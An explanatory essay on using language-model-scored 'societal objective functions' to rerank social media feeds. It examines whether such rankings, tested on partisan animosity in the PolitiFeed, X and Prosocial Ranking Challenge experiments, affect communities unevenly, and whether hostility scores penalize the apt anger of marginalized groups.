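# Uneven effects of societal objective functions across communities, and whether fairness measures serve marginalized groups

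## What a societal objective function is and how it ranks a feed

A societal objective function is a measure of a social value, taken from social science, that a language model applies to social media posts and an algorithm uses to rank them in a feed. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested the method on hostility between supporters of rival political parties. A model scored each political post for how far it might promote such hostility, and the ranking moved high-scoring posts down. In principle, the same procedure works for any goal that social scientists can measure. *Alexandria* (2025) extends it to a library of 78 values from which users choose their own.

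Jia and colleagues also warned about what the method might do to different communities. Judging that warning requires some knowledge of how a feed is ranked.

### How a feed gets its order

According to Meta, most people have more posts in their Facebook Feed than they could browse in one sitting, so the platform has to choose which to show first. Feed ranking means scoring each post and putting the highest-scoring posts at the top. Downranking a post means placing it lower without deleting it.

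On the large platforms the score starts from predicted engagement, the industry's word for what users do to a post: click, like, reply, share. Models estimate the probability that a given user will take each action on a given post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

engagement = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern at several companies. Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" score was a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Twitter's models also predicted whether a post's author would respond to a reply and whether the user would mark the post as uninteresting.

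The weight given to each predicted reaction strongly affects how posts rank. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that in the code Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author then answered for 75. A post with a 40 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply would score 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A post with only a 10 percent chance of a like but a 1 percent chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32 and rank higher. Such weights go out of date quickly, and Twitter had already changed the file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* came out. The practice of scoring posts by predicted reactions has lasted longer. X, formerly Twitter, released new ranking code in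 January 2026, and CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes a model that favours posts likely to draw likes and disfavours those likely to lead to blocks.

Platforms rank by engagement because it keeps people coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay longer and return more than users with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that, as of November 2021, the users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed received about 38 percent fewer impressions (views of posts) per day.

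### Adding a value to the score

A societal objective can enter this sum as one more term:

score = engagement − λ × (value violation)

"Value violation" measures how strongly a post shows the trait that the designer wants less of, and λ (lambda) is the number of points deducted from the post's engagement score for each point of violation. Suppose post A has an engagement score of 10 and a violation score of 20, while post B has 6 and 8. With λ at 0.2, A scores 6 and B scores 4.4, so A ranks first. With λ at 0.5, A scores 0 and B scores 2, so B ranks first. The order flips at λ = 1/3, where the deduction for A's 12 extra points of violation equals its 4-point lead in engagement.

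At λ = 0, the feed is unchanged. As λ grows, engagement matters less, until in the limit it only breaks ties between posts with the same violation score. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) covers the same range for a different value, the credibility of posts on X, from the original ranking to one based on credibility alone.

The formula has no term for who wrote a post or who is reading it, so a violation score of 20 lowers any post's ranking score by the same amount, whatever the post meant to its intended readers. λ also multiplies errors in the violation score. If the model scores a post three points too high, the post loses an extra 3λ, so a platform that raises λ to give the value more weight also increases the effect of the model's errors.

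In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe simple weighted sums as standard industry practice but acknowledge that they cannot capture every interaction between values. They also expect that any platform adopting values would combine them with engagement, because engagement makes money. Jia and colleagues' downranking feed sorted posts by the anti-democratic score alone, which corresponds to the far end of λ. Their results therefore cover the strongest setting but none of the mixtures that a commercial platform would more likely try.

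### From a survey to a ranking

Bernstein and colleagues describe four steps for producing the violation score and using it to rank a feed: choose a construct from social science, turn it into an automated model, test the model against human raters, and put the result into the ranking algorithm. A construct is a concept that social scientists define and measure through fixed questions or coding rules.

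For their construct, Jia and colleagues used an eight-variable scale of anti-democratic attitudes from a study by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, who had used it to compare 25 ways of strengthening democratic attitudes among 32,059 people. The last column of the table shows how well GPT-4, the language model that did the scoring, agreed with human raters on each variable. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's α, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

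| Variable | What it means | GPT-4's agreement with humans (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | .81 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | −.09 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | .73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic conduct to elect one's own side | .32 |
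| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working across parties | .69 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | .61 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | .69 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism of facts that favour the other party's worldview | .51 |

Jia and colleagues had to adapt the scale to turn it into a model, because Voelkel and colleagues measured people's attitudes and a feed consists of posts. They chose to rate each post by how far it would promote the attitude in its audience. Two of the researchers wrote a codebook, a set of rules for rating a post from 1 to 3 on each of eight variables, so a post's total runs from 8 to 24. Some of the rules follow the original scale, while others, such as a check for "emotion or exaggeration", emerged during the writing. The researchers then put the same rules into eight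 prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, without worked examples.

The published prompt for partisan violence, for example, opens with the definition and examples such as threatening messages and online harassment of the opposing party. It then lists three factors: (A) the post shows support for partisan violence, (B1) it contains partisan name-calling, and (B2) it contains emotion or exaggeration. GPT-4 must give a 1 if none of these applies, a 2 if A is absent but B1 or B2 is present, and a 3 if all three are present, then add a short reason. Under these rules, a post that insults the other party gets a 2 for supporting violence even if it never mentions violence. A calmly worded call for violence, with no insult or exaggeration, fits none of the three scoring rules.

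To check GPT-4's scores against human judgment, the same two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand, agreeing closely with each other (α = .895). They used 205 of the posts to refine the prompts and held back the other 200 for the test. On those 200, GPT-4's ranking by total score correlated with the human ranking at ρ = .75, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. GPT-4's total differed from the human total by an average of 1.2 points on the 8-to-24 scale.

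Agreement on the total score is good, but the table shows that it varies a lot between individual variables. On support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 agreed with the humans no better than chance. Jia and colleagues attribute this to rarity, since the humans gave 99 percent of the test posts the lowest rating on this variable, as they did on support for undemocratic candidates. Rarity also makes accuracy misleading. GPT-4 picked the right rating for support for undemocratic candidates 97.5 percent of the time, but a model that answered "1" to everything would have done slightly better. Jia and colleagues argue that the variables with weak agreement barely affected the final ranking because they hardly varied from post to post. This is fair for their sample but less reassuring for a feed where such posts are common.

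Later work suggests that the scoring step does not depend on GPT-4. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 4,562 posts for 19 basic human values on a scale from 0 to 6 and compared its ratings with those of at least four human raters per post. The model's average distance from the human consensus was 0.95 points, against 1.07 for an individual human rater. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), three newer models given the same prompt with a social objective showed the same re-ranking pattern. So models can apply a codebook about as well as people can, at least on average, but these results don't show whether it is the right codebook.

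### What the experiments found

In the fourth step, Jia and colleagues went beyond labelling and re-ranked the feed to learn whether this changes how people feel.

In the first of three studies, in March 2023, the researchers recruited 1,380 Americans who identified with or leaned toward one of the two main parties and randomly assigned them to one of seven conditions. Six groups read a mock site called PolitiFeed, which contained 60 real political posts from Facebook, and the seventh saw no feed. Three of the feeds used scores the researchers had assigned by hand. One moved anti-democratic posts to the bottom, another replaced them with pro-democratic posts, and the third blurred them behind a content warning. The other three feeds ordered posts by engagement, ideological balance, or date. Afterwards, participants rated both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm),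 and the researchers used coldness toward the other party as a measure of partisan animosity.

The experiment measured two of the eight anti-democratic attitudes that make up the score, partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. Compared with the engagement feed, downranking lowered animosity by about 5 points and replacement by 4.5, or .25 and .20 standard deviations (d). These are small effects, after roughly seven minutes of reading. Content warnings lowered animosity by 3.2 points, which could be chance, and readers of that feed felt more strongly that the platform threatened free speech. Satisfaction and time spent on the site did not drop in the downranking and replacement feeds. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

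The second study compared GPT-4 with human raters. In the third, in June 2023, 558 new participants saw an engagement feed, a feed downranked by the human scores, or a feed downranked by GPT-4's scores. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the human scores and 69.3 with GPT-4's, so the model's scores reduced animosity almost as much as the human scores did. These averages cover all participants, but in exploratory analyses Jia and colleagues found the effect mainly among weak partisans.

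In the first study, the chronological feed, which used no model and no democratic value, also resulted in animosity 4.8 points lower than the engagement feed. It differed from the downranking feed by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .94). People who saw no feed had the lowest animosity, 8 points below the engagement group. Jia and colleagues suggest that engagement ranking itself may be the greatest danger. They argue for downranking because platforms want to curate, and it lets them do so without the extra animosity. That argument is realistic, since chronological feeds tend to reduce usage, but the experiment shows the harm of engagement ranking more clearly than the benefit of adding a democratic value.

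It is also unclear how much of this carries over to real platforms. The "engagement" feed sorted posts by their public totals of likes, comments and shares, whereas a platform predicts what each user will do. Every post was political, but Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up about 6 percent of tweets and 2 percent of Facebook posts. Participants also answered right after reading, whereas a newer field experiment on X, by Gauthier and colleagues, looked at more lasting effects. Nature Asia reports that moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed, although the algorithmic feed had shifted the political priorities of users assigned to it. These outcomes differ from a thermometer reading, so the finding does not contradict Jia and colleagues, but it suggests that removing engagement ranking may not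 reverse its earlier effects.

### Why no feed is free of values

Bernstein and colleagues argue that feeds already have values in them before a platform adds a political one. An algorithm can't rank posts without some notion of which content is good. Engagement ranking treats content as good if an individual reacts to it, and this, they argue, favours personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Engineers apply the same values again when they test a change, because they judge it mostly by how often people open the app. A platform that leaves societal values out of the score is therefore choosing to favour the values that remain.

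Engagement is also an imperfect guide to what users care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 X users with the values they reported in a survey. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them, since people also engage with what makes them angry.

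The argument that no feed is neutral seems right, since even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. But it doesn't by itself justify adding any particular value. When somebody picks a value as a target, rather than the feed promoting it as a by-product, other people can ask who picked it and why. Bernstein and colleagues regard this as an advantage of explicit objectives, but they leave open who should decide.

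They also acknowledge that well-intended changes can go wrong. Facebook's attempt to promote conversation between friends spread more misinformation. When the company tried downranking posts that its users considered "bad for the world", it dropped the change because people used Facebook less. The second case is a reason to be cautious about the finding that PolitiFeed's readers stayed just as long.

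### The authors' warning

The same formula and λ apply to every post, although people post in different ways. A community here is a set of people on a platform who share an identity, a language variety or conversational norms, whether or not they form a formal group. A marginalized group has less social power or standing than others, and institutions tend to overlook its interests. A false positive is a post wrongly scored as having the trait that the system pushes down. For example, members of a marginalized group might write angrily about an injustice, and the model might score the post as partisan hostility when it contains none. A group's base rate is the share of its posts that really have the trait.

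Engineers can measure such differences with a fairness metric, a statistic that compares how a system treats groups, for example the gap between their false positive rates. A fairness intervention is a change to the data, the model or the ranking that aims to improve such a metric.

Jia and colleagues note that a language model may misjudge a community's posts if it interprets that community's language poorly, and that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice. They warn that societal objective functions "may have uneven impacts across diverse communities", and that even attempts at algorithmic fairness may fail to address what marginalized communities need. They conclude that future research should include those communities' input and examine the effects on them. Michelle Lam, one of the paper's two lead authors, says in Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually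 Promotes Societal Values* (2024) that testing how values trade off matters more as the method reaches communities with "different norms and needs".

For the claim about fairness they cite three works: Reuben Binns's *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (2017), *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) by Robert Gorwa, Binns and Christian Katzenbach, and Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019). All three predate societal objective functions, so none of them could have tested one. Jia and colleagues broke their results down only by party and strength of partisanship, so their experiments do not settle the matter either. The warning is a reasonable conjecture, but three questions remain open: whether one objective can help some communities while harming others, whether fairness metrics capture what marginalized groups need, and who is entitled to be consulted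 when somebody chooses the objective.

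## How an average benefit to readers can hide a loss to some of them

Researchers have mostly reported the average effect of a new ranking across all their participants. That average can improve even when some participants end up worse off, so it can't show on its own whether an objective helps some communities while harming others.

### What counts as an uneven impact

A ranking rule's impact on a community is the change in some outcome for that community's members, compared with the feed they had before. For a community g:

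impact on g = average outcome for g under the new rule − average outcome for g under the old feed

A new feed's impact is uneven when it changes outcomes by different amounts in different communities. Whether it does can depend on which old feed it is compared with. PolitiFeed's downranking feed did clearly better than the engagement feed but not the chronological one, and a community could similarly gain less than others compared with one old feed but the same amount compared with the other. The definition also concerns changes in outcomes, not their levels. If one community gets twice as much abuse as another and a new rule cuts both amounts by the same number of posts, the impact is even, although the first community still gets more.

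Most experiments measure outcomes for readers, such as which posts they see and how warm or angry they feel afterwards. But many users are also authors, who care how many people see what they write. A user might feel a little calmer after reading but lose half the audience for their own posts, and a survey about feelings would record only the change in mood.

A community can also lose something that belongs to no single member, such as a lively discussion. Suppose each post in a group's discussions draws 0.9 further posts on average, so that the average discussion runs to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 posts. If downranking cuts every post's reach by a third and replies fall in proportion, each post draws only 0.6 further posts, and the average discussion shrinks by three quarters, to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 posts. These numbers are invented, but replies do lead to more replies. A survey of how individuals feel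 would probably miss the change.

An uneven impact is not necessarily unjust. A rule that ranks threats lower disadvantages people who post threats more than people who don't, and few would object. Equal impacts can also be unfair. Losing a tenth of one's audience is a nuisance to a newspaper columnist and perhaps a disaster for a support group that has nowhere else to meet. An experiment can measure a difference between communities, but that measurement doesn't settle whether anyone has a legitimate complaint about it.

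### A one-point gain

Imagine a platform that tests a new ranking and rates each user's experience on a 100-point scale. Ninety percent of users gain 2 points and ten percent lose 8. The average change is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8 − 0.8 = +1

so the new ranking looks like an improvement and the platform adopts it.

The smaller the group, the larger the loss that an average can absorb. If a share p of users each lose L points while everyone else gains G, the average still rises as long as

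L < G × (1 − p)/p

If each reader in the majority gains 2 points (G) and the minority makes up 10 percent of readers (p), each minority reader could lose almost 18 points and the average would still rise. If the minority makes up 1 percent, the limit is 198 points, which is more than the whole scale. Every reader in that minority could drop from 100 to 0 and the average would still rise by 0.98 points.

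Large platforms usually make such decisions with A/B tests, in which they give the new ranking to a random set of users and compare that set's average with everyone else's. In the example, the test would measure the one-point gain correctly. To find the loss, someone would have to break the result down by group, which requires knowing who belongs to each group. A platform generally knows a user's country and language setting. It may well not know their race or sexuality, often for good privacy reasons, and it doesn't record who belongs to a community that shares a way of talking.

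Harm to some readers can even raise the measured average. If the ten percent who lose 8 points leave the platform before the final measurement, only the readers who gained remain, and the average gain doubles to 2. An analyst who measures only the remaining users will miss this, but can catch it by checking whether more people left under the new ranking than under the old one.

Someone who cares only about the total could still defend the change, since 900 people in every thousand are better off and the gains outweigh the losses. Someone who combines gains and losses differently, for example by giving extra weight to whoever does worst, could reject it. But people can only have this argument if they know the loss exists.

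Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* that most interventions affect different people differently. Yet most research still estimates how well an intervention works on average, as von Hippel and Schuetze note in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*. But effects can differ without harming anyone, as when an intervention helps one group by 3 points and another by 1. The claim that a feed makes one group better off and another worse off is much stronger and needs its own evidence, because the effect has to change sign between groups.

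### The field experiment on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a societal objective on people's own feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Three of the six researchers had also worked on PolitiFeed, and the new experiment used the same eight anti-democratic attitudes. Participants read posts that X had chosen for them, which addresses one of the main doubts about the earlier work.

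The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes the method, which did not need X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts from X's "For You" feed before it appeared on screen. A small language model first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then labeled each one yes or no for each of the eight attitudes, and the system flagged any post with at least four. This rule is coarser than PolitiFeed's 8-to-24 total because it treats a post with three attitudes the same as a post with none.

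The participants were American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political or social content. For three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven it altered the feeds of those in the treatment groups, while the control groups kept the original order. In all, 1,256 people completed the ten days, split between two parallel experiments:

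- In the reduced-exposure experiment (727 people), the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed. A post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes dropped by 150 places. Treated participants saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts than the control group.
- In the increased-exposure experiment (529 people), the extension inserted flagged posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. Treated participants saw 23 percent more of them.

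The main outcome was participants' warmth toward supporters of the other party, on the same 0-to-100 thermometer as before. Participants gave their ratings in surveys before and after the experiment and in response to short questions inside the feed.

| Experiment | When participants answered | Change in warmth, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | After the experiment | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
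| Fewer flagged posts | In the feed | +3.24 | 1.21 to 5.27 |
| More flagged posts | After the experiment | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| More flagged posts | In the feed | −2.56 | −4.53 to −0.59 |

A 95 percent interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The two post-experiment intervals come close to zero, so neither result is very strong alone. Together they are more convincing, because warmth moved one way when exposure increased and the other way when it decreased. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American partisans.

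The treatment also affected participants' emotions, but only briefly. In the feed, participants who saw fewer flagged posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness almost 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated both higher by similar amounts. The survey after the experiment showed no such difference. Time on X, daily visits, likes and reposts did not change significantly, and dropout rates were similar with and without the treatment.

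The conditions favoured finding an effect. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain urges caution because the experiment ran during the most heated phase of the campaign, among people with a lot of politics in their feeds, and measured only short-term effects.

The same rule also affected some feeds more than others. Before the intervention, the system flagged 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent of those in Democrats' feeds. The rule therefore stood to push down a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds, regardless of how readers reacted. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the model scored posts from both sides correctly.

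### What "no significant difference" can rule out

Piccardi and colleagues also looked for moderators, traits that make an effect larger or smaller. They chose the traits before collecting the data, which protects against searching for a striking subgroup afterwards. None of the traits significantly changed the effect.

Descriptions of this result vary in scope. The abstract in *Science* refers to "no detectable differences across party lines". The preprint concludes more broadly that the intervention did not disproportionately affect any political leaning or demographic group. The press release on EurekAlert! extends this conclusion to any particular group of users.

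The version in the abstract is the safest. The preprint's discussion of moderators names party identification and explains how the analysis grouped levels of education, income and perceived social standing. The notes to the public data that Piccardi and colleagues released show that the analysis also used age. The data include gender and race but not sexual orientation, so nobody can use them to check whether gay and straight participants responded differently. The gender data are also limited, because only about 12 of the 622 people in the main reduced-exposure analysis identified as neither male nor female.

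For groups that are in the data, the trouble is precision. The standard error of an estimate measures how far it typically strays from the truth by chance, and a 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. The interval for reduced exposure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the standard error is

(4.06 − 0.15) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 1.0 point

The standard error of 1.0 points is for the whole sample. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so for a group that makes up a tenth of the participants, the error is 1.0/√0.1 ≈ 3.2 points, larger than the main effect of 2.11.

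To show that a group responded differently, a researcher must compare its response with everyone else's, and the gap between the two includes the sampling error of both estimates. For a group that makes up a share p of the sample, the standard error of the gap is about 1.0/√(p(1 − p)). The table below applies this formula to the reduced-exposure experiment, assuming that answers vary about as much within each group as in the whole sample. The last column gives the true gap that a researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, which is the usual standard for an adequate study.

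| Group compared with everyone else | Share of the 622 | Smallest observed gap that reaches significance | True gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 32% | 4.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Black participants | 15% | 5.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Any group of one tenth | 10% | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |

Even the comparison by party is imprecise. If Democrats had warmed by 3.4 points and Republicans had cooled by 0.7, the average would still have been 2.11 points, and the gap between the parties would have fallen just short of statistical significance. For a group making up a tenth of the participants, the experiment could reliably detect a gap only if it was more than four times the main effect.

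The experiment could still detect a large gap between groups. In the invented example, where a tenth of users lose 8 points and the rest gain 2, a researcher who tested for the 10-point gap would find it about 85 percent of the time. But if a tenth of the participants lost 3 points and the rest gained about 2.7, for an average gain of 2.11, the same test would miss that loss about six times in ten.

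These figures are generous because they assume a single comparison. Anyone who tests many groups will find some differences by chance, and EGAP's methods guide, *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warns about both multiple comparisons and ad hoc searches. Piccardi and colleagues adjusted for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence from each test. That is good practice for a scientist who wants to avoid reporting a false discovery, but it also makes a real harm to a small group easier to miss. A platform deciding whether to re-rank everyone's feed might reasonably prefer a few false alarms to missing such a harm.

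The researchers sized their study to detect an average effect, so none of this is a criticism of its design. They planned for a 95 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 2 to 2.5 points. The interval they obtained suggests that the chance was closer to 50 percent for a true effect of 2 points, so the study had little precision for estimating effects in subgroups.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the main effect when the group makes up a tenth of the sample, a researcher would need roughly 12,000 participants instead of 622. Making the group half the sample would reduce this to about 4,400, so researchers who want to know how a feed affects a particular minority will probably have to recruit its members deliberately.

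### Where differences have turned up

How even PolitiFeed's benefit looks depends on how researchers group readers. Jia and colleagues report that it held for both liberals and conservatives, so it looks fairly even across political sides, but it appeared mainly among weak partisans. This suggests a smaller benefit, not a loss, for strong partisans, who may be the people a designer most wants to reach.

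Research on existing feeds also usually divides users by politics. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm made both left-leaning and right-leaning users feel worse about the other political side than tweets from a chronological feed did. The algorithm's tweets also made users overall feel better about their own side, but this effect was not significant among left-leaning users.

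The most useful evidence on race and gender comes from a much larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2024 and February 2025, it randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal desktop feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives reordered posts by how constructive a model rated them, and one of them also pushed down toxic posts. A third replaced political posts with posts that went against party stereotypes, a fourth replaced them with posts that a model predicted both parties would value, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

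Taking the five together, Stray and colleagues found a small fall in hostility between parties, of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers then compared Democrats with everyone else, white participants with everyone else, and men with everyone else. The table shows four of their eight survey outcomes for the party and race comparisons, in standard deviations.

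| Outcome | Everyone | Democrats | Not Democrats | White | Not white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 | −0.026 | −0.032 | −0.026 | −0.026 |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.049 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | +0.047 | −0.147 | +0.019 | −0.108 |
| Trust in other people | +0.062 | +0.055 | +0.075 | +0.040 | +0.107 |

The feeds were mainly meant to change hostility, and their effect on it looks even by race. The estimated difference in effect between white and non-white participants was zero, give or take about 0.03 standard deviations. The true difference could therefore be as large as the average effect, but not several times as large. This is much better evidence of an even effect by race than the experiment on X could provide.

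The average change in news knowledge across all participants was close to zero, and Stray and colleagues accordingly report no effect. But participants who were not Democrats did worse on the news quiz by 0.147 standard deviations, while Democrats did slightly better, though not significantly so. This is the closest real case to the invented example, since the average almost completely hides a loss in one part of the sample. The loss is modest, the quiz was short and covered only recent headlines, and non-Democrats are not a marginalized group as such, but the result shows that the problem can occur in practice.

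Eight outcomes and three ways of dividing the sample give 24 comparisons between groups. Seven of the gaps were significant at the 5 percent level, while chance alone would produce about one. Some of the unevenness is therefore probably real, although the outcomes overlap, which makes the count weaker evidence than it seems. Only the party gap in news knowledge remains significant under a strict correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5 percent threshold by 24.

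The racial gaps in knowledge and trust are more tentative. Non-white participants seem to have lost some news knowledge relative to white participants but gained more trust in other people. Judging whether the feeds were good or bad for non-white users would therefore require weighing news knowledge against trust. The only significant gender difference was in news knowledge, where men did better than everyone else.

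These comparisons are also averages. "Not white" combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American participants with people of several ethnicities, so a gain to one of these groups could hide a loss to another. "Not male" combines women with non-binary people. The subgroup figures also pool the five feeds, which did not all have the same effects. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened participants' reported experiences by 0.068. The feed that promoted constructive posts and pushed down toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much, without significantly worsening reported experiences. The pooled figure would not reveal whether a group did badly under one feed and well under another.

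The survey did not ask about sexual orientation. All the participants lived in the United States, as did those on PolitiFeed and in the experiment on X, so none of the three studies can show how a feed designed around American party politics would affect people elsewhere.

Both field experiments have another limit that recruiting more people would not remove. The extension changed what a few thousand people saw, on platforms with many millions of users. An author whose posts it pushed down lost only a handful of readers, and conversations on the platform carried on as before. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate the effects of applying such a ranking to everyone. They expect those wider effects to be positive, because less polarized users share less polarizing material and authors may adapt to what the ranking rewards. They may well be right on average. But a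 community whose posts tend to score high on the penalized trait would lose its audience only if the ranking applied to everyone. An experiment on readers could therefore find no harm to the community's members and still miss this loss of audience, which would be the larger harm.

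## Whose idea of the value is built into the score

Researchers who test a re-ranked feed take the score as given and measure how the feed affects readers. A score can do well in such a test, and agree closely with human raters, even if it reflects only one community's idea of the value. Jia and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of the two researchers who had written the codebook. This comparison can't show whether other people would have written the same codebook.

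### Three posts under one codebook

Consider three invented posts:

- An insult: "Democrats are lying traitors, every last one of them!"
- A protest: "I am furious. They closed the polling places in our neighborhoods. This voting law is racist!"
- A warning: "The police killed a man on our street last night. Don't trust them, and don't talk to them without a lawyer."

The ratings in the table come from applying the published rules to these posts by hand, and they run from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong). Where a combination of features fits none of the written rules, the table shows the lower rating. Where it shows two numbers, the rating depends on a judgement call. The protest's rating depends on whether "racist", said of a law, is a term that reduces trust, and the warning's depends on whether the post contains emotion.

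| Variable | Insult | Protest | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Social distrust | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Social distance | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
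| Total | 18 | 15 or 18 | 12 or 19 |

If "racist" counts as a term that reduces trust, the protest and the insult get the same score. The warning scores well below the insult if a rater finds the warning calm, but above the insult if the rater finds emotion in it.

Emotion matters this much because all eight prompts include it. Under the written rules, a political post whose only feature is "emotion or exaggeration" scores 14 instead of the minimum of 8, whether its author is furious or overjoyed. Name-calling and terms that reduce trust also count more than once, because the prompts for social distrust and for opposition to bipartisanship both list them.

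The human raters seem to have been more lenient than their own rules required. They rated nearly every test post 1 for supporting undemocratic practices, although any post with emotion or exaggeration should get a 2 under the rule, and many political posts surely contain one or the other. Models may apply the rules more literally. Jia and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, and its ratings on this variable differed from the humans' on 37 of the 200 posts. In nearly all of these cases, its rating must have been higher.

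Few people would dispute a high score for the insult, but the protest is harder to judge. The prompt for undemocratic practices uses closing polling stations in areas that support the other side as an example. The protester objects to something very similar and gets a 2 for *supporting* undemocratic practices, because the objection is angry. Opponents of the law would call the post a defence of democracy, while supporters might reply that anyone who calls the law racist is calling them racist, and that such accusations are why the parties hate each other. Both could be right. The score concerns a post's effect on its audience, so an accusation can still raise the score if it is true.

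The codebook defines social distrust as distrust of people in general, and the survey question behind it asks whether most people can be trusted. The person who wrote the warning distrusts one institution, for a stated reason. Neighbours might read the post as practical advice, while police officers might think it makes the street more dangerous for everyone. A better codebook could separate the two kinds of distrust, and the warning would then score lower on social distrust. But rewording the codebook would not settle the argument over the protest, because the two sides already agree about what that post means.

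### The argument from fitting anger

The protest suggests a more general objection to scoring hostility, which has three premises:

1. Anger can be a fitting response to injustice.
2. People who suffer more injustice have more occasion for fitting anger.
3. The score pushes down posts with a hostile tone, including posts that express fitting anger.

It seems to follow that the score costs people who suffer more injustice more than it costs everyone else.

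Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, defends the first premise by separating whether anger does any good from whether it fits the facts. An unfaithful lover who warns that anger will only lead to more cheating may be right about the consequences, but the betrayed partner still has reason to be angry. Srinivasan holds that anger is apt only if its object is a real moral wrong, the angry person knows about the wrong and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion. She argues that apt anger is valuable in itself, because someone who knows about an injustice but feels nothing is missing something, much like someone who knows a painting is beautiful but isn't moved by it.

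Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse. Victims of injustice must then choose between responding aptly to their situation and improving it. Having to make that choice is a further wrong, which she calls affective injustice. Her example is a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where James Baldwin spoke angrily about what America had done to Black people and William F. Buckley answered that such anger would only hurt them. A score for partisan hostility resembles Buckley's answer in one respect, since it rates a post entirely by its effects.

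Other philosophers reject the premise or its importance. Martha Nussbaum holds that anger involves a wish for payback, which would make it always misguided. Srinivasan replies that someone betrayed by a friend may only want the friend to recognize the hurt. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, accepts that an accurate appraisal of a wrong is justified on epistemic grounds but argues that people ought to abandon anger anyway. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, would count more anger as apt by dropping one of Srinivasan's conditions, that a person's own reason for being angry must match the fact that justifies the anger.

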